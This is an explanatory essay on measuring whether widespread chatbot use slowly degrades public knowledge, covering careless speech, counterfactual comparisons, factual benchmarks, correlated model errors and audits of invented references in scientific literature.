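# How to detect slow damage to public knowledge from widespread chatbot use

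## What would count as slow damage to public knowledge?

Slow damage to public knowledge would mean that a society knows less after years of using chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to look up facts, study and draft documents. This could happen even though the chatbots' answers are mostly right, because small errors could accumulate and people could give up studying and checking that they used to do. No single answer would look harmful, so any loss would appear only when someone compared whole bodies of writing, classes of students or populations over time.

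In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) call one suspected cause of this damage "careless speech", meaning chatbot output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains small inaccuracies, misleading references or one-sided information.

### Careless speech

Under their definition, text is careless speech if it answers a factual question in a form that an average user would reasonably take as true and has at least one of seven defects: wrong or invented facts, sources from a single school of thought, missing context, no sign of uncertainty, no references, references that are not based on the work they name, or a faulty summary of a source. An answer can therefore be careless speech even if every sentence in it is true.

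Wachter and colleagues consider chatbot errors that most people would miss more dangerous than errors that are easy to expose. When they asked Bing's chatbot about the indictment of Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, it described a political scandal and linked to a newspaper article, although no prosecutor had ever indicted Johnson. A quick search would expose that error. ChatGPT 3.5 misstated the birthplace of one of the researchers. In another answer, it wrongly listed explicit consent as a necessary basis for handling personal data under EU privacy law, an error that most people who are not privacy lawyers would miss. All these answers come from 2023 models, so they illustrate the kind of error but don't show how often current models make it.

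Cases in such a broad category are hard to count. The authors concede that reasonable observers can disagree about whether a given answer belongs in it. For example, two graders might well disagree about whether a summary left out vital context. Researchers who want numbers tend to count one narrow type of case, such as references to works that do not exist.

EU policy defines disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive or to gain economically or politically, and that may harm the public. No one spreads careless speech with such an aim. The companies behind chatbots want them to be persuasive and helpful, and Wachter and colleagues locate the carelessness in the companies' design choices because they assume a model has no intentions to blame. They also say the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", which means talk whose speaker does not care whether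 it is true, does not fit well, because developers do tune their models towards truth alongside other aims. The lack of a deliberate aim affects detection, because an investigator can look for the stories a propaganda campaign pushes at a chosen audience, whereas careless errors can occur anywhere and the person who receives one seldom knows it.

A language model tends to repeat statements that occur often in its training text. It does well on questions with one familiar answer and worse where the right answer is rare, disputed or recent, but its tone is equally confident in both cases. Russell calls the apparent truthfulness of the output a "happy statistical accident" in the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*. Researchers and teachers who are short of time then use the text for summaries, first drafts, lessons and even peer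 review. The text takes almost no effort to produce, but finding its mistakes takes an expert who is willing to look. Some of it ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train the next models, so the harm can build up. By the same process, majority accounts of history and science would crowd out minority ones without anyone intending it.

The paper's most telling example is the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of it, replacing English words with dictionary equivalents but keeping the English sentence structure. Few people visited the site, so the entries got little scrutiny. A trusted public source can evidently carry a systematic error when hardly anyone who could spot it is reading. When ChatGPT was asked to answer in Scots in a January 2024 test for the paper, it wrote accented English. The paper only infers from the similarity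 that ChatGPT learned its bad Scots from the encyclopedia, and the original errors were made by a person.

Wachter and colleagues are making a legal case. EU law mostly deals with speech that does acute harm, such as defamation, whereas they liken careless speech to environmental damage, which is neither immediate nor tangible to any one person. They propose a legal duty on the companies to align models with reliable evidence, draw on a range of sources and report publicly on how they do it. They do not measure the harm, which they describe as resistant to measurement. A legislator may reasonably act on a plausible risk before anyone has measured it, but their argument leaves open whether the damage is happening.

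### Three routes

Careless speech is only part of what could go wrong. Chatbot use could damage public knowledge in three ways, and each needs its own kind of measurement.

False content can enter records and beliefs. For example, a scientist pastes in an invented reference, a student memorises a wrong date, or a volunteer adds a garbled summary to an encyclopedia. To measure this kind of damage, researchers would count the errors, trace where they end up and check whether anyone removes them.

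People can stop doing the work that builds knowledge even if every chatbot answer is correct. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, explains why this would be a loss using the idea of reflective knowledge, which is a true belief that someone can also give reasons for. Most beliefs fall short of this. Commuters reasonably cross a bridge without checking the engineering because engineers somewhere understood the standards and can revise them when new evidence comes in. If the engineers also take the answer on trust, the bridge may still stand, but fewer people can explain why or notice that the standard no longer fits.

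Better models do not prevent the loss of practice and could make it worse. Hila expects people to have less incentive to reason through a task as the model's performance improves. Classroom studies test this idea when they look for lower retention after chatbot use, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people also tend to give up sooner.

Public sources can shrink or become more alike. Someone who asks a chatbot in private leaves no question or answer on a forum for the next person to find. Sources can also become less varied without shrinking. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes the danger as "monocultures" that favour certain ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing evidence. Every page in a monoculture might be accurate, but the harm would come later, when the favoured method turned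 out to have a flaw and no one still used another.

### From one person to everyone

A student who skips a derivation loses something, but this does not obviously harm public knowledge. Hila distinguishes individual from societal effects. Local epistemic threats ("epistemic" means "related to knowledge") arise when individuals hand their learning and reasoning over to a model. Global epistemic threats are the large-scale consequences, when a society's beliefs rest on fewer reasons that anyone has checked.

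Individual and collective standards affect each other. Once a critical mass of people accept lower standards, shared knowledge becomes less well founded, and future models have less reliable material to draw on. The new norm then puts pressure on individuals. For example, if most of the staff at an accounting firm let a chatbot reconcile the figures, deadlines might shorten to match, and a newcomer who wants to work through the ledger by hand might look slow. Hila makes a philosophical argument and doesn't estimate how many people would form a critical mass. Hila also allows for self-correction, since a shortage of reliable knowledge would give people a new reason to produce some.

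*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review by thirty researchers, groups the evidence for such effects under three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (letting a tool do one's thinking) and feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output. The first mechanism is broader than careless speech because it includes deliberate misuse. The reviewers judge that feedback loops are already making ideas more alike, and that the three mechanisms probably amplify one another. For example, a person who has practised thinking less is easier to mislead, and others then learn from what that person writes. But the review presents evidence for each mechanism separately, and the amplification is the reviewers' analysis of how the mechanisms would interact.

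A feedback loop between people and AI is not in itself evidence of damage to public knowledge. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) combines cognitive offloading and model collapse, the deterioration of models trained on other models' output, in one small mathematical model. The same feedback structure can lead to improvement, a steady state or decline, depending on how heavily people rely on AI. The model is too simple to forecast which will occur, but it gives a reason for caution about *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which treats it as settled that AI deployments together progressively destabilise shared knowledge, even though no single one undermines it.

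### A definition that evidence could contradict

"Erosion of shared truth" is too loose to test. A workable definition of degradation is a specific outcome, in a specific population, that is worse than it would have been without chatbots and stays worse.

The definition names the outcome so that a critic can't switch to essay quality if test scores don't fall, and it names the population so that no one applies a result about undergraduates in one course to people in general. It also requires the loss to last, which rules out temporary dips, such as a bad year while teachers redesign their exams. The table applies the definition to one possible measure for each route.

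| Route | Outcome | Population | Comparison | Sign that it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False content enters records | Share of references to works that do not exist | One year's papers in one field | The same papers, written without chatbots | Errors still uncorrected years later |
| People stop doing the work | Score on a test without AI | Pupils in one course | The same course with the usual materials | The gap remains months afterwards |
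| Public sources shrink or converge | New questions with useful answers | One public forum | The activity the forum would otherwise have had | No recovery, and no replacement elsewhere |

The comparison is the hard part, and most of this field's technical terms deal with it. The example of a gardener trying a new fertiliser can illustrate them.

If a gardener starts using fertiliser this summer, last summer's tomato crop is the **baseline**, the level before the change. This summer's crop is heavier, but this summer was also sunnier. To isolate the fertiliser's effect, the gardener needs the **counterfactual**, which is how much the same plants would have borne this summer without it, and nobody can weigh that crop. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that if the goal is to learn how chatbot use affects people and society, the right counterfactual is whatever people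 would have been doing otherwise. That might be searching the web, reading a textbook, calling a friend or doing nothing at all.

A little arithmetic shows how far baseline and counterfactual can diverge. Write B for a population's average score before chatbots, W for its score now and C for the score it would have now without them. Then

W − B = (W − C) + (C − B).

The left side is the change that anyone can see. On the right, W − C is the effect of chatbots and C − B is the drift that would have occurred anyway. Suppose reading scores fell from 70 to 66, and would have fallen to 67 regardless. Chatbots then account for one point of the four. Now suppose scores stayed at 70 when better teaching would have lifted them to 73. The line on the chart is flat, and the damage is three points. (The figures are invented.)

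Researchers have to estimate C because they can't observe it. In a **randomized trial**, the gardener tosses a coin for each plant and fertilises it only if the coin lands heads. Sun, soil and slugs then differ between the two groups only by chance, so any difference in the plants too large to be chance is due to the fertiliser. A **quasi-experiment** uses an accident in place of the coin. For example, if the shop runs out of fertiliser on Wednesday, neighbours who came on Monday have some and those who came on Thursday have none. Comparing their plants is informative, but it gives weaker evidence than a randomized trial because early shoppers may be keener gardeners.

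The **standard deviation** (SD) is the usual spread within a group. If tomato plants average 4 kilograms of fruit each and about two in three bear between 3 and 5, the SD is about 1 kilogram. A fertiliser that adds half a kilogram then has an effect of 0.5 SD. Researchers report effects in SDs so they can compare tests with different scales.

A randomized trial can assign some students to use a chatbot for a month and others to go without, but both groups still read the same web and the same journals. If chatbots have degraded those sources, they have done so for everyone in the trial, so comparing the groups will not reveal the damage. Trials are therefore better at detecting Hila's local threats than the global ones.

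### The net effect

A chatbot's errors count as damage only if people would otherwise have done better, and often they might not have. Many searches end at a bad web page. Many students have no tutor, and a chatbot's patient explanation may teach them something they would never have learned. Chatbots can also help correct the record by finding mistakes that human readers missed in a manuscript or an encyclopedia entry. Hila lists better understanding and greater curiosity among the possible gains from disciplined use. Despite their alarm, Yang and colleagues think AI could improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default.

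*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Chatbots handled false propaganda narratives better than search engines did, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned roughly as much as people who used a search engine. Both results concern politics, where journalists and fact-checkers have often already published corrections. A misstated privacy rule attracts no such attention, so chatbots that handle propaganda well may still produce careless speech on other subjects.

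Chatbots could also benefit public knowledge if people put the effort they save into harder contributions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the findings that would undermine the fear of knowledge erosion. A drop in a forum's routine questions may therefore do little damage if people keep asking difficult ones there.

We therefore need to measure the net effect, which counting chatbot errors alone does not give. If a chatbot misleads 4 people in 100 on some question, and the web pages it replaced misled 8, an audit of the chatbot alone will show four errors but not the improvement. Even a complete count could not always be reduced to one number, because the routes have no common unit. For example, a population might hold fewer false beliefs than before but also have fewer people who can detect new ones.

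## Why do tests of single answers miss these harms?

Developers and outside testers usually judge a chatbot's reliability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. A program puts each question to the model, marks the answers against the key and averages the marks. The average describes only the model's answers. Damage to public knowledge also depends on how many people receive those answers and what they do with them, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

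### How a factual benchmark works

AA-Omniscience, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a current example. For the first version, a program wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Each question has one short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heat content of coal coke in million BTU per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. The model being tested has no web access and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second model marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted.

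The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

A wrong answer therefore cancels a right one, while declining to answer does not change the score. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". Hallucination usually means false content that a language model produces as if it were fact, but this rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. It is not the share of the model's answers that are false.

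Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and just under 5% wrong, and gives a partial answer or none to the rest. The best score in the first version, a year earlier, was 4.8, even though its questions were easier.

None of these figures measures the error rate ordinary users encounter. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on many companies' models to make sure they were hard enough. People also ask chatbots many easy questions, and many chatbots search the web before they answer. The benchmark also gives every question equal weight, even though a million people may ask one question and nobody may ask another.

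A fixed list of questions covers only what its writers thought to ask. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) instead had three models (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B) write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the individual claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. In a random sample, the sources supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted only about 1%. The other 30.5%, which the sources couldn't settle, might be obscure truths or plausible inventions. These models are weaker than today's leaders, so the percentages are out of date. But careless speech would be hardest to catch among the unsettled claims, and a benchmark with an answer key has none of these, because its builders leave out any question they can't answer themselves.

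### Consistent errors

An average score also doesn't show whether a model makes occasional mistakes on different questions or fails the same ones every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested this with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with the same task but slight changes to the names, wording or layout. Each model attempted every prompt six times.

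The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get a whole family of four prompts right, with four tries at each prompt and no mistakes in the sixteen answers. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

Errors in reading images account for 73% of the wrong answers on this test, which does not measure factual knowledge. Its designers kept only prompts that at least one model in their trials had failed. Human testers working alone with pen and paper got 91% of the original prompts right, so the best models did better on single tries than a typical person.

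On the exam, GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, was wrong on 2.2% of single tries. If those errors had been random, it would have got sixteen answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time, because it failed the same few prompts almost every time and rarely failed the others. Asking such a model one of those questions again would rarely reveal the mistake, and almost everyone who asked it would get a wrong answer. Other models were less consistent. Across all 18 that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

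Different models also tended to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. In 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the well-known form of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the detail the designers had changed. This fits the earlier observation that language models do best on questions with one familiar answer.

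### From an error rate to false beliefs

To estimate how many false beliefs chatbots create, we need to multiply the error rate by several other numbers:

lasting false beliefs per week = users × factual questions per user × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers believed × share of those remembered.

The table works this through with invented inputs.

| Factor | Invented value | Running total per week |
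|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion people |
| Factual questions per user | 5 | 6 billion answers |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 2% | 120 million wrong answers |
| Share of wrong answers that users believe | 50% | 60 million false beliefs |
| Share of those that users remember | 20% | 12 million lasting false beliefs |

The first three rows describe exposure, meaning how much chatbot output people receive and how accurate it is. The last two depend on the users. A benchmark helps estimate only the third row.

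Twelve million false beliefs a week is one for every hundred users, so an average user would acquire one about every two years. That is too rare for anyone to notice a pattern from personal experience.

Models with the same error rate can differ greatly in the share of their errors that users believe. Suppose two models both score 98% on a benchmark. If the first model's mistakes are absurd and users believe only 5% of them, the result is 1.2 million lasting false beliefs a week. If the second model's mistakes are subtle and users believe 90% of them, the result is 21.6 million. This is why Wachter and colleagues worry most about errors that people would miss.

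We also have to subtract from the 12 million the false beliefs that the replaced sources would have caused. If people would have taken all 6 billion questions to web pages that were wrong 4% of the time, and would have believed and remembered those errors as readily as they do chatbots' errors, the pages would have caused 24 million false beliefs a week, so chatbots would be preventing 12 million a week.

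A more accurate source can still do more harm if people trust it more. Suppose the web pages would have been wrong 3% of the time, but people would have believed only a quarter of the errors because they saw several pages that disagreed. The web pages would then have left 9 million false beliefs, 3 million fewer than the chatbot, even though the chatbot makes fewer mistakes. Without the chatbot, people would also not have asked some of the questions, so they would have avoided the false beliefs from those answers but missed the far more numerous true ones.

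At the same benchmark score of 98%, the damage that builds up depends on how long errors last. If people form 12 million new false beliefs a week and each lasts a year on average, the total levels off at about 620 million, or one for every two users. If each lasts ten years on average, the total levels off at about 6.2 billion, or five per user.

Errors can spread beyond the person who asked. Suppose each false belief leads on average to R new ones in other people, each of those leads to R more, and so on. The weekly total becomes

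12 million × (1 + R + R² + …) = 12 million / (1 − R), if R is less than 1.

With R = 0.5 the total doubles to 24 million, and with R = 0.9 it reaches 120 million. A mistake about the plot of a film probably has an R close to zero, but one that a teacher copies into a worksheet could have a high R. People can pick up the mistake without ever having used a chatbot. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient whose doctor uses a model to take clinical notes in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. They treat evaluating models, their users and society as separate tasks.

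The product also leaves out any loss of practice in reasoning, since it comes to zero whenever the error rate does.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Correlated errors are errors that many people share because they got them from the same or similar models. They can make a population's mistakes harder to catch even when the average error rate stays the same.

Imagine n people, each of whom has a probability p of being wrong about a given fact. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if one person's mistake makes another's no more likely, and 1 if everyone is always right or wrong together. The share of people who are wrong averages p, and its variance from one fact to the next is

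p(1 − p) [1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)].

This formula comes from adding the n individual variances, each p(1 − p), to the n(n − 1) covariances between pairs of people, each ρp(1 − p), and dividing the total by n². The first term in the bracket shrinks to zero as the population grows, but the second does not.

If a million people each have a p = 2% chance of being wrong on a question and their errors are independent, the share who are wrong has a standard deviation of 0.014 percentage points. About 20,000 people are wrong on each question, give or take 140. If their errors instead have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 9.9 percentage points. Hardly anyone is wrong on most questions, but a large part of the population is wrong on a few. A benchmark would measure an error rate of 2% in both cases.

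When errors are independent, people can catch them by comparing notes. If three people each have a 2% chance of getting an answer wrong and they go with the majority, their error rate falls to about 0.1%. If all three ask the same chatbot and get the same answer, the rate stays at 2%. An author, a reviewer and an editor who each check a claim with similar models would likewise find no disagreement to investigate.

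Shared errors existed long before chatbots. A misprint in a popular textbook, for example, reaches every pupil who uses it. Shared errors can also be easier to correct, because a developer who fixes one model fixes it for all its users. So the concern is whether chatbots have made people's errors more correlated than textbooks and search engines did, and whether anyone finds the shared errors.

No one seems to have measured ρ for the beliefs of a whole population, but several researchers have measured how much models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance among three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came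 from different companies and had different architectures. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but have more of those errors in common.

That agreement rate is a different measure from ρ, which also depends on how often two models are wrong on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average correlations between about 0.38 and 0.53, depending on the test and the pool of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.33 to 0.39 when nine models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other.

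Kohli turns the correlation into an effective number of independent voters, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of models. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. The formula comes from the same algebra as the variance above, so a million people with ρ = 0.5 would be equivalent to about two independent people. Panels of human annotators on the same tasks were equivalent to between four and six independent annotators. People who work without chatbots also share errors, but in Kohli's data they were about twice as independent as the models.

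A ρ of 0.5 is therefore near the top of what researchers have measured between models. It could be higher among users of a single model. It is probably much lower for a whole population, because people use different tools, some check the answers and many never ask a chatbot. But even a small correlation matters in a large population. With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points, a hundred times the figure for independent errors.

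The average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. In one mathematics test, all 67 of Chen's models missed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. That is about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of AI models. With only 17 cases, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4.

People misled by the same model may believe different falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that one model, asked for the same date three times, gave three different wrong answers. Users of that model would hold different false beliefs, and they would discover the problem when they compared answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) describes the opposite case, "self-consistent errors", in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. These errors are more dangerous to shared knowledge because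 users who compare answers would find that they match and could take this as confirmation.

Asking a second chatbot may give little protection against a wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate this agreement because they offer few wrong options.

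### Proposals to measure people instead of answers

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mainly by Google researchers, proposes treating a chatbot as an intervention and measuring its effects on people over time with the tools of the behavioural sciences. It gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. If all ten mentions come in one conversation, the user may just be exploring the topic, but if they come once a week for ten weeks, they may point to a serious problem. The amount of text could be the same in both cases, and a test that looks at one session would miss the difference.

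Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways to collect evidence of these harms, and want researchers to combine them. Controlled trials can show that a chatbot caused a change, but participants drop out, and those who know that researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently. Field studies of real conversations cover far more people and tasks, but they cannot establish causes, and the companies that run the chatbots hold most of the data. Researchers can also have a language model play the user over many sessions, which lets them study dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. However, simulated users drift into unrealistic behaviour over long periods, and they cannot reveal a kind of harm that is missing from the model's training data.

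The trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks and looked at outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence. The same designs could measure what people know, but a few weeks is short for damage that might take years. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that companies mostly optimise their chatbots for each user's satisfaction and leave effects on groups, including the loss of shared facts, to later audits. A longer study of individual users would not fix that by itself.

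*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an ordinary benchmark. It turns expert judgments and existing tests into 809 measures of how a model behaves towards a user. In one learning example, guiding a student towards a solution counts as good behaviour, and completing the task without explaining it counts as bad. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the chatbot, and another model judges the result.

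Across ten leading models and 48,540 conversations, the chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviour, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. In a sample that experts reviewed, a majority of them agreed with the automated judge 83.3% of the time.

ImpactBench can detect when a chatbot does a student's homework for them, which a test of factual accuracy cannot. But no person takes part in its conversations, so it measures behaviour that experts expect to help or harm people without testing whether it does. Its six-turn conversations are also much closer to a single answer than to years of use. Adding more automated judges might not make the scores much more reliable, because Kohli's nine judges often made the same errors.

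### The case for benchmarks

Unlike long trials, benchmarks are cheap and repeatable. Chen's reported experiments, on as many as 67 models, cost about $270. When Jackson and colleagues ran their benchmark ten times on a sample of models, the scores barely changed. Developers can also run a benchmark before they release a model, whereas a trial has to expose people to the model to find out whether it harms them.

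If a developer halves the error rate and nothing else changes, the number of false beliefs also halves, whatever the true values of the unmeasured factors. But people may reasonably trust a more accurate chatbot more. If the error rate in the table fell from 2% to 1% while the share of errors that users believed rose from 50% to 100%, there would still be 12 million false beliefs.

Benchmark testers could also put the same questions to search engines to estimate how often the sources chatbots replace are wrong. They could weight questions by how often people ask them, and report how often all the leading models fail on the same question. Regular audits already track changes over time by putting the same questions to chatbots every month.

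Such a series is hard to keep going for years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models take only months to master tests that the designers had expected to stay difficult for years. Testers then replace the easy questions, so new scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. When Artificial Analysis removed such questions from AA-Omniscience in October 2026, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Anyone who wants to compare chatbots' accuracy in 2026 and 2036 will need to keep some questions in the test long after every model can answer them.

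## How many invented references have entered the scientific record?

Benchmarks test what chatbots answer, but not which errors people copy into lasting records. The reference lists of scientific papers are the easiest place to look for such errors. An expert may need days to judge whether a paper's claim is true, but a database search can usually show whether a work it cites exists. Careful authors working unaided might misspell a title or get the year wrong, but they seldom cite a work that does not exist. A chatbot can produce such an invented reference by combining real researchers' names, a likely title and a suitable journal.

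*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models by asking them for references in 40 areas of computer science. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid. The rate in published papers should be far lower, because those models date from 2025 or earlier and authors can discard a chatbot's bad suggestions. Several teams have tried to measure that rate.

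### The excess over a baseline

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, collected 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three archives of preprints, which are papers that authors post before a journal has reviewed them. The team then looked for every cited title in four steps:

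1. They searched a combined copy of two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A small language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They cleaned up the remaining titles and searched again, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a clearly matching record or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

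The remaining references were unmatched, meaning that an automated check could not find them in any database. Some are invented, but others contain a misspelling or cite an obscure journal that no database covers. Zhao and colleagues estimated how many were invented from the rise in the unmatched share, without sorting the references one by one. Their baseline was the share from 2020 to late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, because it had been fairly stable over that period. As a hypothetical example, if 1.0% of references were unmatched before chatbots and 1.4% are unmatched now, they would count the extra 0.4% as invented.

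The share of unmatched references began to climb in 2023 and rose fastest from mid-2024. The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data.

| Archive | Contents | Excess share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
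| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in the four archives for 2025. About a third of that total is a projection, because they assumed that the trend up to August continued until December. The total also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August figure, though the team read only a 10% sample of its papers.

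Invented references are spread across many papers, usually with only a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A few fraudulent authors inventing whole reference lists would have produced the opposite pattern. It seems more likely that many authors accepted a chatbot's suggestions and missed one or two bad ones. SSRN is a partial exception, since the share of papers there with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2 points.

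Invented references are also more common where the writing shows signs of AI. Zhao and colleagues estimated chatbot use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found a correlation of 0.44 between estimated use and the rate of invented references across subfields, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers show the same link. Authors working alone or in small teams had higher rates, as did those who had published little before.

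Existing checks stopped few of the invented references. arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not audit reference lists. The manuscripts they rejected had a much higher rate of invented references (2.2% by August 2025) than those they accepted, but the team estimates that 79% of the invented references still got through. To test peer review, the team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the suspected inventions remained. Some of these may be real but unindexed works, which editors had no reason to remove, so the survival rate for actual inventions may be lower. The comparison also leaves out preprints that journals rejected.

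The method's weak point is its baseline, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also count as invention. For example, authors might have begun to cite newer preprints that databases had not yet indexed. The link with AI-style writing makes this less likely to explain the whole rise, although fast-moving fields may both use chatbots more and cite newer work. The method can also undercount because it checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes.

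### Why two audits of one archive disagree

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published another large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 2.47 million open-access papers that PubMed Central added between January 2023 and February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

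That is 0.004% of references, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues measured something different in the same archive and got 0.27%, or one in 370.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz's team |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | All that looked academic, in a 10% sample | Only those with a PubMed identifier |
| What counts as invented | The rise in titles that no search finds | A title that differs from the record under its identifier and is in no database |
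| Checks on single references | Manual checks to improve the matching, but no verdict on each reference | Automatic filters; 91% of final flags correct |
| Period of the result | August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| Result | 0.27% | 0.004% |

Part of the gap arises because Topaz's average includes 2023, when invented references were still rare. By the last quarter of 2025, the team was finding 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. It checked about 39 references per paper, so 0.013% of the references checked were invented. This is three times the team's average but still a twentieth of 0.27%.

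The choice of references probably explains much of the rest. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that Topaz's team excluded every reference without a PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed, the main index of medical research, gives to each paper. A nonexistent work has no such number, so an invented reference could enter the check only if it carried another paper's number. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), a later study by the same group, describes the invented references found in the check as plausible titles paired with identifiers that lead to unrelated papers.

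The exclusion removed 28.5 million references, or 23% of the total. The two audits' results would match if the invented share of those references had reached a little over 1% by late 2025. That is possible, since Zhao and colleagues' estimate for SSRN is higher. But references without an identifier also include many books, reports and articles in local journals. These are the real works that a title search is most likely to miss, so the disagreement is largely about the references that are hardest to check.

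The count also depends on how strictly a study screens suspicious references. Topaz's team ran each one through several filters to remove false alarms. They estimated precision, the share of flagged references that are invented, at 91%, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 are probably invented. They did not estimate recall, the share of all invented references that they caught, and filters that remove doubtful cases tend to lower it. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, complained in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the team's letter gave too little detail about its methods.

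A smaller audit suggests that Topaz's team missed many invented references. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker, on a random sample of just over 4,000 publications from 2025. The software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference that seemed not to exist, 22 cited only real works, and 13 were unclear. The journalists did not check a few hundred publications with lower scores, so the sample probably contains more than 65 with invented references. Even 65 is 1.6% of the sample, seven times the share that Topaz's team found for 2025. The sample covered all subjects and included books and conference papers, which may explain some of the difference. If the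 rate held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invented reference.

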